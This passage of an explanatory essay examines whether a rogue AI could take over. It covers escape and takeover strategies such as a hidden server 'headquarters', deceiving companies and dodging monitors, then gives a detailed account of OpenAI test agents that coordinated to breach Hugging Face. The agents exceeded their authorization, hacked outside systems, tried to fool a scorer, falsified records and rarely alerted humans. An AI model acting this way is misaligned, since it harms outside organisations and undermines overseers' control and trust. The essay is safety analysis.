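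Some reviewers of Ricón's essay were less reassured. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also advised Karnofsky, replied that an AI might take over part of a large data centre without the owner noticing. Another reviewer pointed to a study that simulated training a large model on computers connected over the internet. Training took only 1.3 to 3.5 times as long, even when the computers were in eight cities on three continents. But those computers had specialised chips, and Ricón expects their owners to be more careful than the average laptop owner. His argument may also weaken over time, because a model of the same ability may need less hardware each year.

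An AI inside a company also works under close observation. According to Raj, every action by the agents on Anthropic's internal platform passes through an automatic monitor before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person. People plotting in private can avoid such monitoring. But the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor missed, and people can read only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. Monitoring inside one company also doesn't protect everyone else. For example, Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models hacked another company's systems.

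Karnofsky agrees that the possibility of shutdown would make things harder for a large population of AIs. If their hostility became obvious, people could attack or switch off the few areas where most of the servers are. He therefore expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time while companies make more of them for profit, much as revolutionaries hold off attacking until they see a chance to win together.

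Meanwhile, the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, a place where they could run servers without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might deceive a company into believing that its own servers were doing normal work. The headquarters could then grow until attacking it became dangerous. Karnofsky presents all this as speculation. The AIs would be easiest to stop while acquiring their first safe place, which is also when they would have to take the most risks.

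Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AIs small as a precaution could make matters worse. If most of the world's computers were not running AI, a single escaped copy would face little competition for them. It could start with a few hacked servers and a few human helpers, make money, and rent more machines while looking like an ordinary finance business. He quotes Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This scenario is the closest to one AI acting alone, and the one in which the AI starts out most like a small criminal gang.

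### Physical work

An AI has no body, but Amodei argues that it could act in the physical world by controlling existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or by speeding up the development of robots. He adds that it could direct people by email and pay them, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

An AI that uses human helpers faces some of the problems it avoided by copying itself. Helpers can talk, refuse, make mistakes or become suspicious. The AI can reduce these risks by telling each person very little, as human conspirators do, but someone with practical expertise may guess what the work is for.

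Robots would avoid this problem, but somebody has to build them first. Ricón doubts that an AI could design good ones without trial and error and on-site experts. He also expects a factory's employees to notice if the factory suddenly ran itself with machines better than anyone else's.

Experiments also take time. Ricón discusses the writer Kevin Kelly's argument against "thinkism", Kelly's word for the belief that more intelligence is all we need to solve a problem. Kelly's example is that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Ricón accepts this. An AI would have to rent laboratories and hire staff, which would be slower than most takeover stories suggest, though it might still do so in secret.

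A simple calculation shows how much the waiting matters. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project, and an AI thinks k times as fast as people do, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of the original time. Suppose the AI thinks 100 times as fast. A project that is half thinking and half physical work still takes just over half as long as before. If thinking makes up 90% of it, the AI finishes about nine times sooner. Cyberattacks involve little physical work, so speed helps an AI far more there than in building weapons or factories.

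An AI that depends on people to keep the power stations running and make new chips also has a reason not to kill them. Ricón expects that an AI seeking power would not start by releasing a deadly disease, because it would lose the workers it needed. This restraint would weaken as robots replaced people, and it would not apply to an AI that wanted only destruction and didn't care whether it survived.

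### Nuclear-armed opponents

Even a country of geniuses would face governments that can destroy cities. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss whether advanced AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear-armed rivals. The United States would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold. Patell and Guest find it unclear whether this will ever be possible.

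A rogue AI trying to conquer those governments by force would face the same difficulty. It would presumably have to disable almost every weapon at once, including those on submarines, and a few failures could be catastrophic. Ricón doubts that an AI could break into a computer with no network connection unless a person helped, knowingly or not, for example by plugging in an infected drive.

Nuclear deterrence works differently against an AI because states deter one another by threatening cities and people, and an AI has neither. If its copies were running on rented servers in several countries, perhaps including the threatened state itself, there might be no target to strike. A large headquarters would be easier to target, but Karnofsky expects that by the time the AI had one, it might also have enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack, as many small countries do today.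 Nuclear weapons also offer little protection against an AI that gains control by becoming indispensable to the people who command them.

Nuclear weapons could make an AI more destructive without giving it any chance of taking over. Patell and Guest warn that a government may be tempted to attack first if it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even at the risk of nuclear war. A false belief could have the same effect, so an AI that persuaded one nuclear power that another was about to dominate it might cause more deaths than every terrorist group in history.

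## What have AI agents done so far when they acted without authorization?

Karnofsky and Ricón had to imagine what many copies of an AI might do together, but in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of two OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization.

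We know a good deal about the attack because OpenAI published a long technical report and let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found when they spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

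### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw. To prove it succeeded, an agent must bring back a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

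Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The agents kept trying and looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them found that it could leave messages in an internal system that other agents also used, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by July 13 they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this activity, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no model had solved.

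The agents soon learned to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face might hold records showing how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents got into the company's own servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

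Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and found that 97 showed interest in learning about or accessing the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to find or steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more convincing because the agents already had the flags.

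OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days on increasingly ambitious crimes to get around the check. They were evidently very good at hacking but much worse at judging whether it was worthwhile.

### How the agents worked together

Most of the agents had never communicated before, but they soon formed something like an organisation. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and far more time left. The second agent became a manager and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Many of the agents it chose passed work on to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the manager.

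The agents invented rules as they needed them. They set up personal mailboxes, named an "owner" for each shared resource, and gave one another the right to veto risky actions. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. Nineteen agents had signed 429 messages by the end of July 13.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the group. They ran experiments that might end their run or make their task impossible to finish, in order to learn more about the scorer or their own computers. Other agents recruited these volunteers, usually from those with little time left, and sometimes pressured them. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that its sacrifice would "save hundreds" and that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its flag and would fail anyway. The volunteer apparently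 agreed.

The copies behaved more like colleagues than like parts of one mind, which matters for Carlsmith's rule about when copies count as one agent. The 1,200 copies shared most of what they found, even though each had its own task, and the investigators didn't notice any that took the group's help while leaving the shared work to others. But the copies weren't completely selfless. Many of the volunteers thought their own run was already worthless, and one agent removed an experiment minutes before submitting its answer because the experiment might have spoiled its result.

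The agents also worked together badly at times. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them answered. Others overwrote each other's work, raised false alarms, or predicted events that didn't happen. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with much more time, but they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

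A few agents took the most important steps in the break-in itself. One found the login details and then the first way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another was the first to run its own commands on them. Hundreds of others copied and extended these methods. Having so many agents seems to have helped mainly because they could make many attempts at once and successful methods spread quickly.

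### Did any of them refuse?

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part in the attack, and neither OpenAI nor the investigators break down what those agents did. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in, so at most about 50 of the 500 came from that group. The others had probably stopped running before the attack, arrived too late, or used the board only briefly, so it would be a mistake to count the 500 as objectors.

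Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In the one clear example of refusal that the investigators give, an agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to some data. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed, although both were working in a group that was breaking into computers.

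No agent is known to have alerted a person. In about 1,300 records of individual agents, the investigators found three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others reported the problem to the message board instead.

The group's secrecy is less remarkable than its size of 1,200 suggests, because it existed for only five days. In Grimes's model, even his highest leak rate gives a group that large about a 0.4% chance of exposure in that time. Recruitment is a more informative comparison. If somebody invited 533 human strangers to join a crime, we would expect many to refuse and at least one to call the police. The agents' manager took almost no risk by asking, which is a large advantage over any human conspirator.

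Their shared training probably explains much of this. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for tampering with parts of its computer that were off limits. The model had also learned to leave messages for other agents without permission. Hundreds of copies therefore shared these habits before any of them found the message board.

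### How much damage did they do?

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took passwords and keys, including some for the company's private network and its internal messaging service. One agent tried to change some of the company's software, but the change never went into use.

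The effect on customers was small. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be about ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its website. A hidden change to a popular model could have reached many users.

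The agents also used other people's accounts. They took over a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts four outside accounts, the number OpenAI gave after updating its first statement.

Nobody died, and the direct damage was far below Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold. None of the agents appears to have sought power for its own sake, only access to help with the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

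The agents had administrator-level access to some of the company's systems and mostly used it to look for clues about a test. A criminal gang with the same access might have demanded a ransom, sold the stolen data or destroyed the servers. The damage was limited largely because the agents had no use for doing more, which is more reassuring about the agents' aims than about what they could have done.

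### How people found and stopped it

Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had received several warnings, some of them two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving messages for one another during training; some reached the internet | One OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
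| June 26 to July 4 | Took control of an internal OpenAI system for distributing software, then overloaded it | An alert led OpenAI staff to the test on June 27, but they let it continue; on July 5, OpenAI shut the system down |
| July 7 and 8 | Started new tests and created a new message board | OpenAI had approved the restart |
| July 10 to 13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access |
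| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 and 20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to discover the link with Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI admits that its incident responders had not understood how important the message board was, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff who saw one odd event at a time had little reason to suspect a group of agents, which no company had faced before.

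Luck may also have helped end the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down, but don't know what. Most of the activity had ended by the time Hugging Face locked the other agents out the next day.

Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and later to reconstruct it. In Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company says it first turned to leading models, but their safety rules blocked parts of the analysis, so it switched to another model, GLM. Hugging Face had to work around the usual safeguards to investigate attackers that were running without some of them.

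Stopping the agents permanently took longer than stopping the attack. OpenAI wiped the first message board on July 6, but new agents built another within two days. They could do this even if no copy survived the wipe, because the model itself tended to build them. On July 19, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain control of a system that OpenAI had repaired. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything running on the family of models behind the attack, but it then found one more version still running and stopped it on July 29.

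This was the easy case for defenders, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, they weren't trying to survive, and the company could switch them off at any time. It still took nine days from OpenAI's discovery to find the last version. The defenders in our earlier calculation, who had to clear every copy from 20 separate places, would have a much harder job.

For several days, nobody uninvolved in the attack knew who was responsible. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, this would have been an international crisis. Agents with no aims involving governments could therefore still cause a dangerous dispute between them, if one government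 mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack.

### Compared with human intruders

The agents worked much like a skilled human team. They found a way in, collected passwords, gained broader permissions and moved from one system to the next. OpenAI notes these similarities and thinks companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on a single server to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

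These agents differ from good human hackers more in numbers and persistence than in speed, because the humans can also move through a network in hours. Very few criminal groups could put 700 skilled people on one break-in, keep them working day and night, and have nearly all of them drop their other projects within hours of a promising discovery.

Human intruders usually take more care than the agents did to avoid people's attention. The agents often tried to get past automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. A few agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions, but the agents also left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could read them.

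At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data considered falsifying their records, and about 7% succeeded in making the record show something other than what had happened, although only in small tests. They were trying to fool the scorer, but an AI that wanted to hide from people could use the same skill to do more harm. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the records its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in the records OpenAI gave them.

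These findings about motives and concealment are less certain than the basic facts of the attack. The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that was also behind about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught these agents making errors and describing the attackers too generously, and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The investigators also had no access to the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

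### Other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, but it wasn't the only incident. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, and it wants the companies to keep systematic records and let independent researchers examine the worst cases. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations.

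Some of this behaviour has appeared in more than one place. Several researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have done so too. Dubach notes that OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as separate from incidents involving a company called Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. If so, the problem is wider than one faulty test.

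Training and testing may make such behaviour more common than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that customers normally get, the rate could be more than 100 times lower. In the runs it examined, OpenAI also found that an automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

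These are OpenAI's own early results, and the agents in July might have behaved differently under the same protections. Even if bad behaviour became 100 times less common, companies running very large numbers of agents would still see some of it. Still, going by these figures, the July attack is probably a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will commit crimes, though it is a better guide to what a large group of agents can do without the usual protections.

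All this evidence comes from computer systems, where an AI can act without a body. There is less evidence about physical work, and it suggests that AI is less useful there. In a 2026 randomized trial, 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory, some with help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to the main outcome. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might do better, and the trial tested beginners rather than trained scientists. Still, the result is consistent with Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons.

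## Would other AI systems hold a rogue one back?

The other agents on the message board were best placed to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but hardly any of them tried. However, almost all of them were copies of one model, working on similar tasks. We might expect more resistance if one AI turned hostile while thousands of different ones kept working for people, guarding bank accounts, checking software and watching for intruders.

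### The case for many AIs

Yann LeCun, one of the computer scientists behind modern AI, has long thought that fears of an AI takeover are exaggerated. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking post in which LeCun compares building a robot that takes over the world to building a car with a huge engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off, saying that someone would have to make many stupid mistakes at once. LeCun told Gizmodo that society already has checks and balances that keep evil from gaining unlimited power, and that the same would be true of AI. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* also attributes to him the idea that well-intentioned people could use more powerful defensive AIs to counter the misuse of AI.

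Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety suggests in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs and people could form an alliance, so that an AI that tried to seize control would have to fight all the others. No single defender would need to be stronger than the attacker. He calls the alliance an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up some of their power in return for protection. Humans already form similar alliances. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male takes the best of everything, but humans are harder to dominate because weaker people band together against a would-be tyrant and because weapons let a small person defeat a large one.

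Hendrycks spends most of his paper arguing that competition will favour selfish AIs, because companies will choose whichever systems get results. But this alliance doesn't depend entirely on its members' goodwill, since even a selfish AI has a reason to stop a rival from dominating it.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Suppose every new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance it doesn't share our values. If a large number survive, about a tenth will share them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think we would be safer with many, because a friendly minority could defend our interests and people might still have some influence in a coalition, as small countries do.

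Their main worry is a long war between AIs, which could kill human bystanders even if many of the AIs were friendly. Their conclusion is therefore tentative.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, one AI may end up killing nearly everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in our buildings.

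Buterin thinks our choices now partly determine how easily the leading AI could destroy everybody else, but he doesn't promise that people would win. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore distrusts plans to build a single dominant AI with good values, because nobody could oppose it if its values turned out to be bad.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

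Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) offers a more general reason to expect AIs that work for people to keep a rogue one in check. The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt you, so the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

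Suppose people control 99% of the world's money, computers and factories, and a rogue AI controls 1%. People also have AIs that are as capable as the rogue and really work for them. The rogue will use its share to gain more influence, perhaps by investing, doing research or winning political allies. If we divide what people own among 99 groups with 1% each, every group can tell its AI to do the same kind of thing and should get about the same return. If they all do, the rogue still has only about 1% of the influence at the end.

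The people don't need to know yet what future they want. Their AIs can gather flexible influence, such as money or control of a company, and leave the decision about how to use it for later.

This argument is about takeover rather than deaths. One per cent of the world's resources is more than most countries have, and a rogue AI could use it to kill a great many people without increasing its share. The assumption also doesn't imply that anyone would catch the rogue AI.

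Christiano's assumption depends on people having AIs that work for them. If nobody knows how to build such an AI, the 99% of resources that people control may be worth much less than the rogue's 1%, because the rogue can use its share far better. The assumption is therefore useful mainly as a statement of what safety research has to achieve.

Other AIs can also fail to hold back a rogue one because people and AIs need different things. People need food, clean air and somewhere to live, so an AI that protects them has to spend resources that a rogue can spend on fighting. Christiano has suggested that, in the worst case, friendly AIs might preserve people's minds on computers until the fighting ended. Nobody has the technology to do this, and many people would not regard it as survival.

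Another problem is that some people care little about the distant future, so a rogue that cares about it more will invest more of its resources. Christiano thinks this gives the rogue a one-time advantage but doesn't change how the competition works after that. He is more worried that people will hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. The rogue's share would then grow without it outcompeting anyone, much as Cortés gained an army from people who had their own reasons for helping him.

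Wei Dai objected to the post that people make mistakes, so an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than a rogue AI that answers to nobody. Christiano replied that a good assistant wouldn't follow narrow orders such as "start a car company". The user would ask it to make money and to keep the user in control of the company and its profits, and the AI would work out how. This answers part of the objection, but it requires the user to trust the AI with plans the user may not be able to understand.

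### How close in ability must the defenders be?

Hendrycks says an alliance of AIs, which he calls a Leviathan, works only while no AI is more powerful than all the rest combined, so even a large alliance can fail. He points out that power often concentrates among a few, and gives the example of eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of humanity.

The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* turns this idea into a simple model. Suppose M defenders, each with ability x, try to shut down one rogue. Their combined strength is

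a × M^(1 − c) × x

and they succeed if this is greater than the rogue's ability. The number c is the cost of working together. At 0 the defenders cooperate perfectly and their abilities simply add up, while at 1 a group is no stronger than a single member. The number a is below 1 if hiding is easier than catching.

If difficulty cooperating makes a group's strength grow only as the square root of its size, nine defenders are as strong as three who cooperate perfectly. If hiding is also fairly easy, with a at 0.37 (the middle of the range the post considers likely), the nine are barely stronger than one rogue of the same ability. Stopping a rogue ten times as able as each defender would then take about 740 defenders, compared with eleven if they cooperated perfectly and the rogue had no advantage.

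The post covers many combinations of these numbers, assuming that each AI has on average a 5% chance of going rogue. While the AIs are still similar in ability, the chance that a rogue escapes is very probably no higher than 15% with ten AIs, and with 200 it is 1% or less. But if each improvement multiplies an AI's ability, the gaps between AIs widen over time. Once they are very wide, the chance may well be above 10% even with 200 AIs. These percentages come from guesses, and readers are invited to try their own. It is easier to believe the general pattern that extra defenders help a great deal when abilities are close and much less when they are far apart.

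A lead in time can matter as much as a lead in ability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a leading AI that wants to disable its closest rival for good. Let A be the time it needs to prepare and carry out the attack, D the time the rival needs to build a defence, and L how far the rival lags behind. The leader wins if

A < L + D

If the attack takes 30 days and the rival starts 15 days late but needs only three days to defend itself, the rival is ready on day 18, before the attack finishes. If the attack takes six days and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader wins before the rival starts. The rival therefore has to defend itself faster than the leader can attack, by enough to make up for its late start.

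In another example, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance that one AI ends up dominant is at least 92%. The example assumes that an AI can permanently disable its rivals within days, which is probably far beyond a moderately superhuman one. The model also leaves people out. Its rival is a power-seeking AI trying to save itself, so a successful defence could leave us with two dangerous AIs instead of one.

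Yoshua Bengio agrees, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one. His greatest fear is that someone discovers a better algorithm, trains it with the huge resources companies already have, and suddenly has an AI far more capable than any other. The defending AIs would then be too weak to stop it, however many there were.

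### Different flaws

Having more defenders also helps less if they tend to go wrong together. Suppose there are five equally capable AIs, each with a 10% chance of going rogue, and that if a majority (three or more) went rogue, the rest could not hold them back.

Suppose five AIs each have a 10% chance of going rogue. If the chances are independent, a majority goes rogue only 0.9% of the time. Now suppose half of each AI's 10% comes from a single flaw that all five share, perhaps because their makers used the same training method. There is a 5% chance that this flaw makes all five go rogue at once. Otherwise, each AI has a separate chance of about 5.3%, which keeps its total at 10%.

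| What happens | Independent chances | Half the risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI goes rogue | 41% | 28% |
| Three or more go rogue | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five go rogue | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Each AI is just as reliable as before, but a majority is now about six times as likely to go rogue. The table also shows that, with the shared flaw, we would be *less* likely to see any AI go rogue at all, so a long period without incidents might make the more dangerous arrangement look safer.

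The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much of the real risk comes from shared causes. But several of the arguments above depend on independence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect about a tenth of a large population to be friendly only because they treat each new AI as a separate draw. If one training method produced them all, that would be something like a single draw, and the population might be almost entirely friendly or almost entirely hostile. *“Redundant” AI alignment* also assumes independence, and says it doesn't consider what would happen if rogue AIs helped one another.

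A company that uses 10,000 copies of one model as guards may get protection closer to that of one guard than of 10,000. The copies can watch more places, which helps against a different model, but they may all miss the same trick or accept the same excuse from a rogue copy of their own model.

### Permission to act in time

A defender that notices an attack also needs the authority to stop it. Suppose a rogue AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the defender needs a person's approval before it can respond. If approval takes an hour, the rogue AI gets as much done in that hour as a person would in 10 to 100 hours.

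Defenders also have more rules to follow. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this a fundamental asymmetry, because defensive AIs have to obey the law and hostile ones can ignore it. A defensive AI can't legally break into thousands of private computers to look for a rogue hiding on one of them. Hugging Face had a minor version of this problem in July, when the safety rules of leading models blocked parts of its investigation.

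Making an AI safe may also make it less capable. AI researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and a rogue AI has no reason to accept it. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* says a defensive AI would have to keep a strong advantage over every misaligned AI, which the tax would make harder.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) thinks friendly AIs would fail to stop a rogue one in many scenarios, partly because people wouldn't trust them enough to let them do what was necessary. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He doubts that better computer security or global cooperation would solve the problem. He thinks the only workable options may be extreme ones, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such an AI, or relying on friendly AIs that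 wouldn't let people correct them.

That seems too pessimistic for a single, moderately superhuman AI, because people can give a defender limited powers in advance. Banks already let software freeze a suspicious payment without asking anyone. The monitor on Anthropic's internal platform can block an agent's action before it takes effect, but that doesn't give it control of the company. Such powers are more useful against threats people can describe beforehand than against unexpected attacks, which a rogue AI would have good reason to look for.

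Hendrycks warns that AIs with too much autonomy might collude against people, so he doesn't want the alliance of AIs he calls a Leviathan to be fully independent of us. He would like AIs and people to depend on each other, as corals and the algae inside them do. But he struggles to say what people could offer an advanced AI in return, and he expects competition to erode any dependence we create artificially. The alliance would replace the danger of one powerful AI with the danger that the whole system fails, which he thinks is plausibly the smaller risk.

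### When attack is easier than defence

Other AIs might fail to stop a rogue one even if they were equally capable, because some things are much easier to break than to protect. The balance between offence and defence also varies by field, and an attacker can choose the field. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that if a hostile AI could take over by winning in a single area, good defences elsewhere would not save us. It recommends several layers of defence, so that if an attack gets through one layer, another may stop it.

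In computer security, whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage may depend on how much work both sides put in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe an attacker and a defender searching the same software for flaws. If each finds one, the two flaws are probably different, so the attacker gets in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) that suggests the advantage can shift to the defender as both sides invest more.

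Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the attacker finds 50 of them at random. If the defender has repaired 90, the attacker still gets in more than 99.9% of the time. Even if the defender has repaired 99, the attacker succeeds half the time. The defender must repair all 100 to keep the attacker out every time. Defence can therefore look hopeless until nearly every flaw is repaired.

Buterin believes developers can remove all the exploitable bugs, at least from the systems our lives depend on. He argues that if everyone has AIs that are excellent at finding bugs, developers can use them before releasing a program and leave nothing for attackers to find. His evidence that software is heading this way is thin, since it comes from a survey of bug rates that he had an AI tool compile. His reasoning is better, because a developer can examine a program in private for as long as necessary, while an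 attacker usually has to wait until it is in use. But much of the world runs on old software that nobody is rewriting, and a rogue AI could attack that first.

A rogue AI could also try to persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes giving everyone an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. This adviser would be only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. He concedes that it would be hard to get everyone to use one, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key people in companies did. The adviser would itself have to be trustworthy, because it would be very well placed to manipulate its owner.

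### A pathogen

Disease is perhaps the hardest test of the claim that friendly AIs could protect us. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI secretly releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons, which kill most of humanity before anyone can respond.

Buterin thinks people could make such an attack much less likely to succeed. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases to a quarter. Tests that told people immediately when they were infected could cut it to a third of that, and a general boost to the immune system could cut what was left by a third. Together, these measures would reduce the spread 18-fold.

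An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is below one. For measles, one of the most infectious diseases we know, the average is about 15 where nobody is immune. Defences that divide it by 18 would bring it down to about 0.8. If an attacker infected 1,000 people with something equally infectious, there would then be about 6,000 cases in all before the outbreak ended. If the defences worked only half as well, each person would infect about 1.7 others and the disease would keep spreading. A country that installed half the equipment might therefore still have an epidemic, though a slower one.

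Bengio thinks good AIs could lose to a rogue one that used biological weapons. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answers the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people than bad. A rogue AI could choose the kind of attack that most favours the attacker, he writes, and prepare it in secret. If it released a disease, the disease would spread exponentially while the defenders were still looking for a cure. People rarely use biological weapons in war, largely because a disease can also kill the side that released it, but that risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

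Buterin and Bengio disagree more about when the defenders start than about biology. Buterin imagines filters and sensors already in place before an attack, while Bengio imagines a search for a cure that begins afterward. Bengio's version is closer to the present situation, because few buildings have such equipment. Buterin admits that introducing many of his measures quickly would be unrealistic. He expects AI to speed up the work, but people would still need much longer to install a million air filters than an AI would need to design them.

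He also argues that imperfect defences can be useful. An AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of partly failing. This makes sense for an AI with a lot to lose, but the same risk wouldn't deter one that was hiding on a few servers and cared only about destruction.

Friendly AIs might do more good by helping to stop a disease from being made than by racing to find a cure after its release. A rogue would still need to obtain materials, a laboratory and people with practical skills, and Aum Shinrikyo failed at this stage despite its money. Bengio suggests making it harder to order synthetic biology products without registering as a trusted person, and AIs could help suppliers check those orders. Defenders would then have weeks or months to notice something wrong, and would not have to outthink the rogue during an epidemic.

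### The Washington war game

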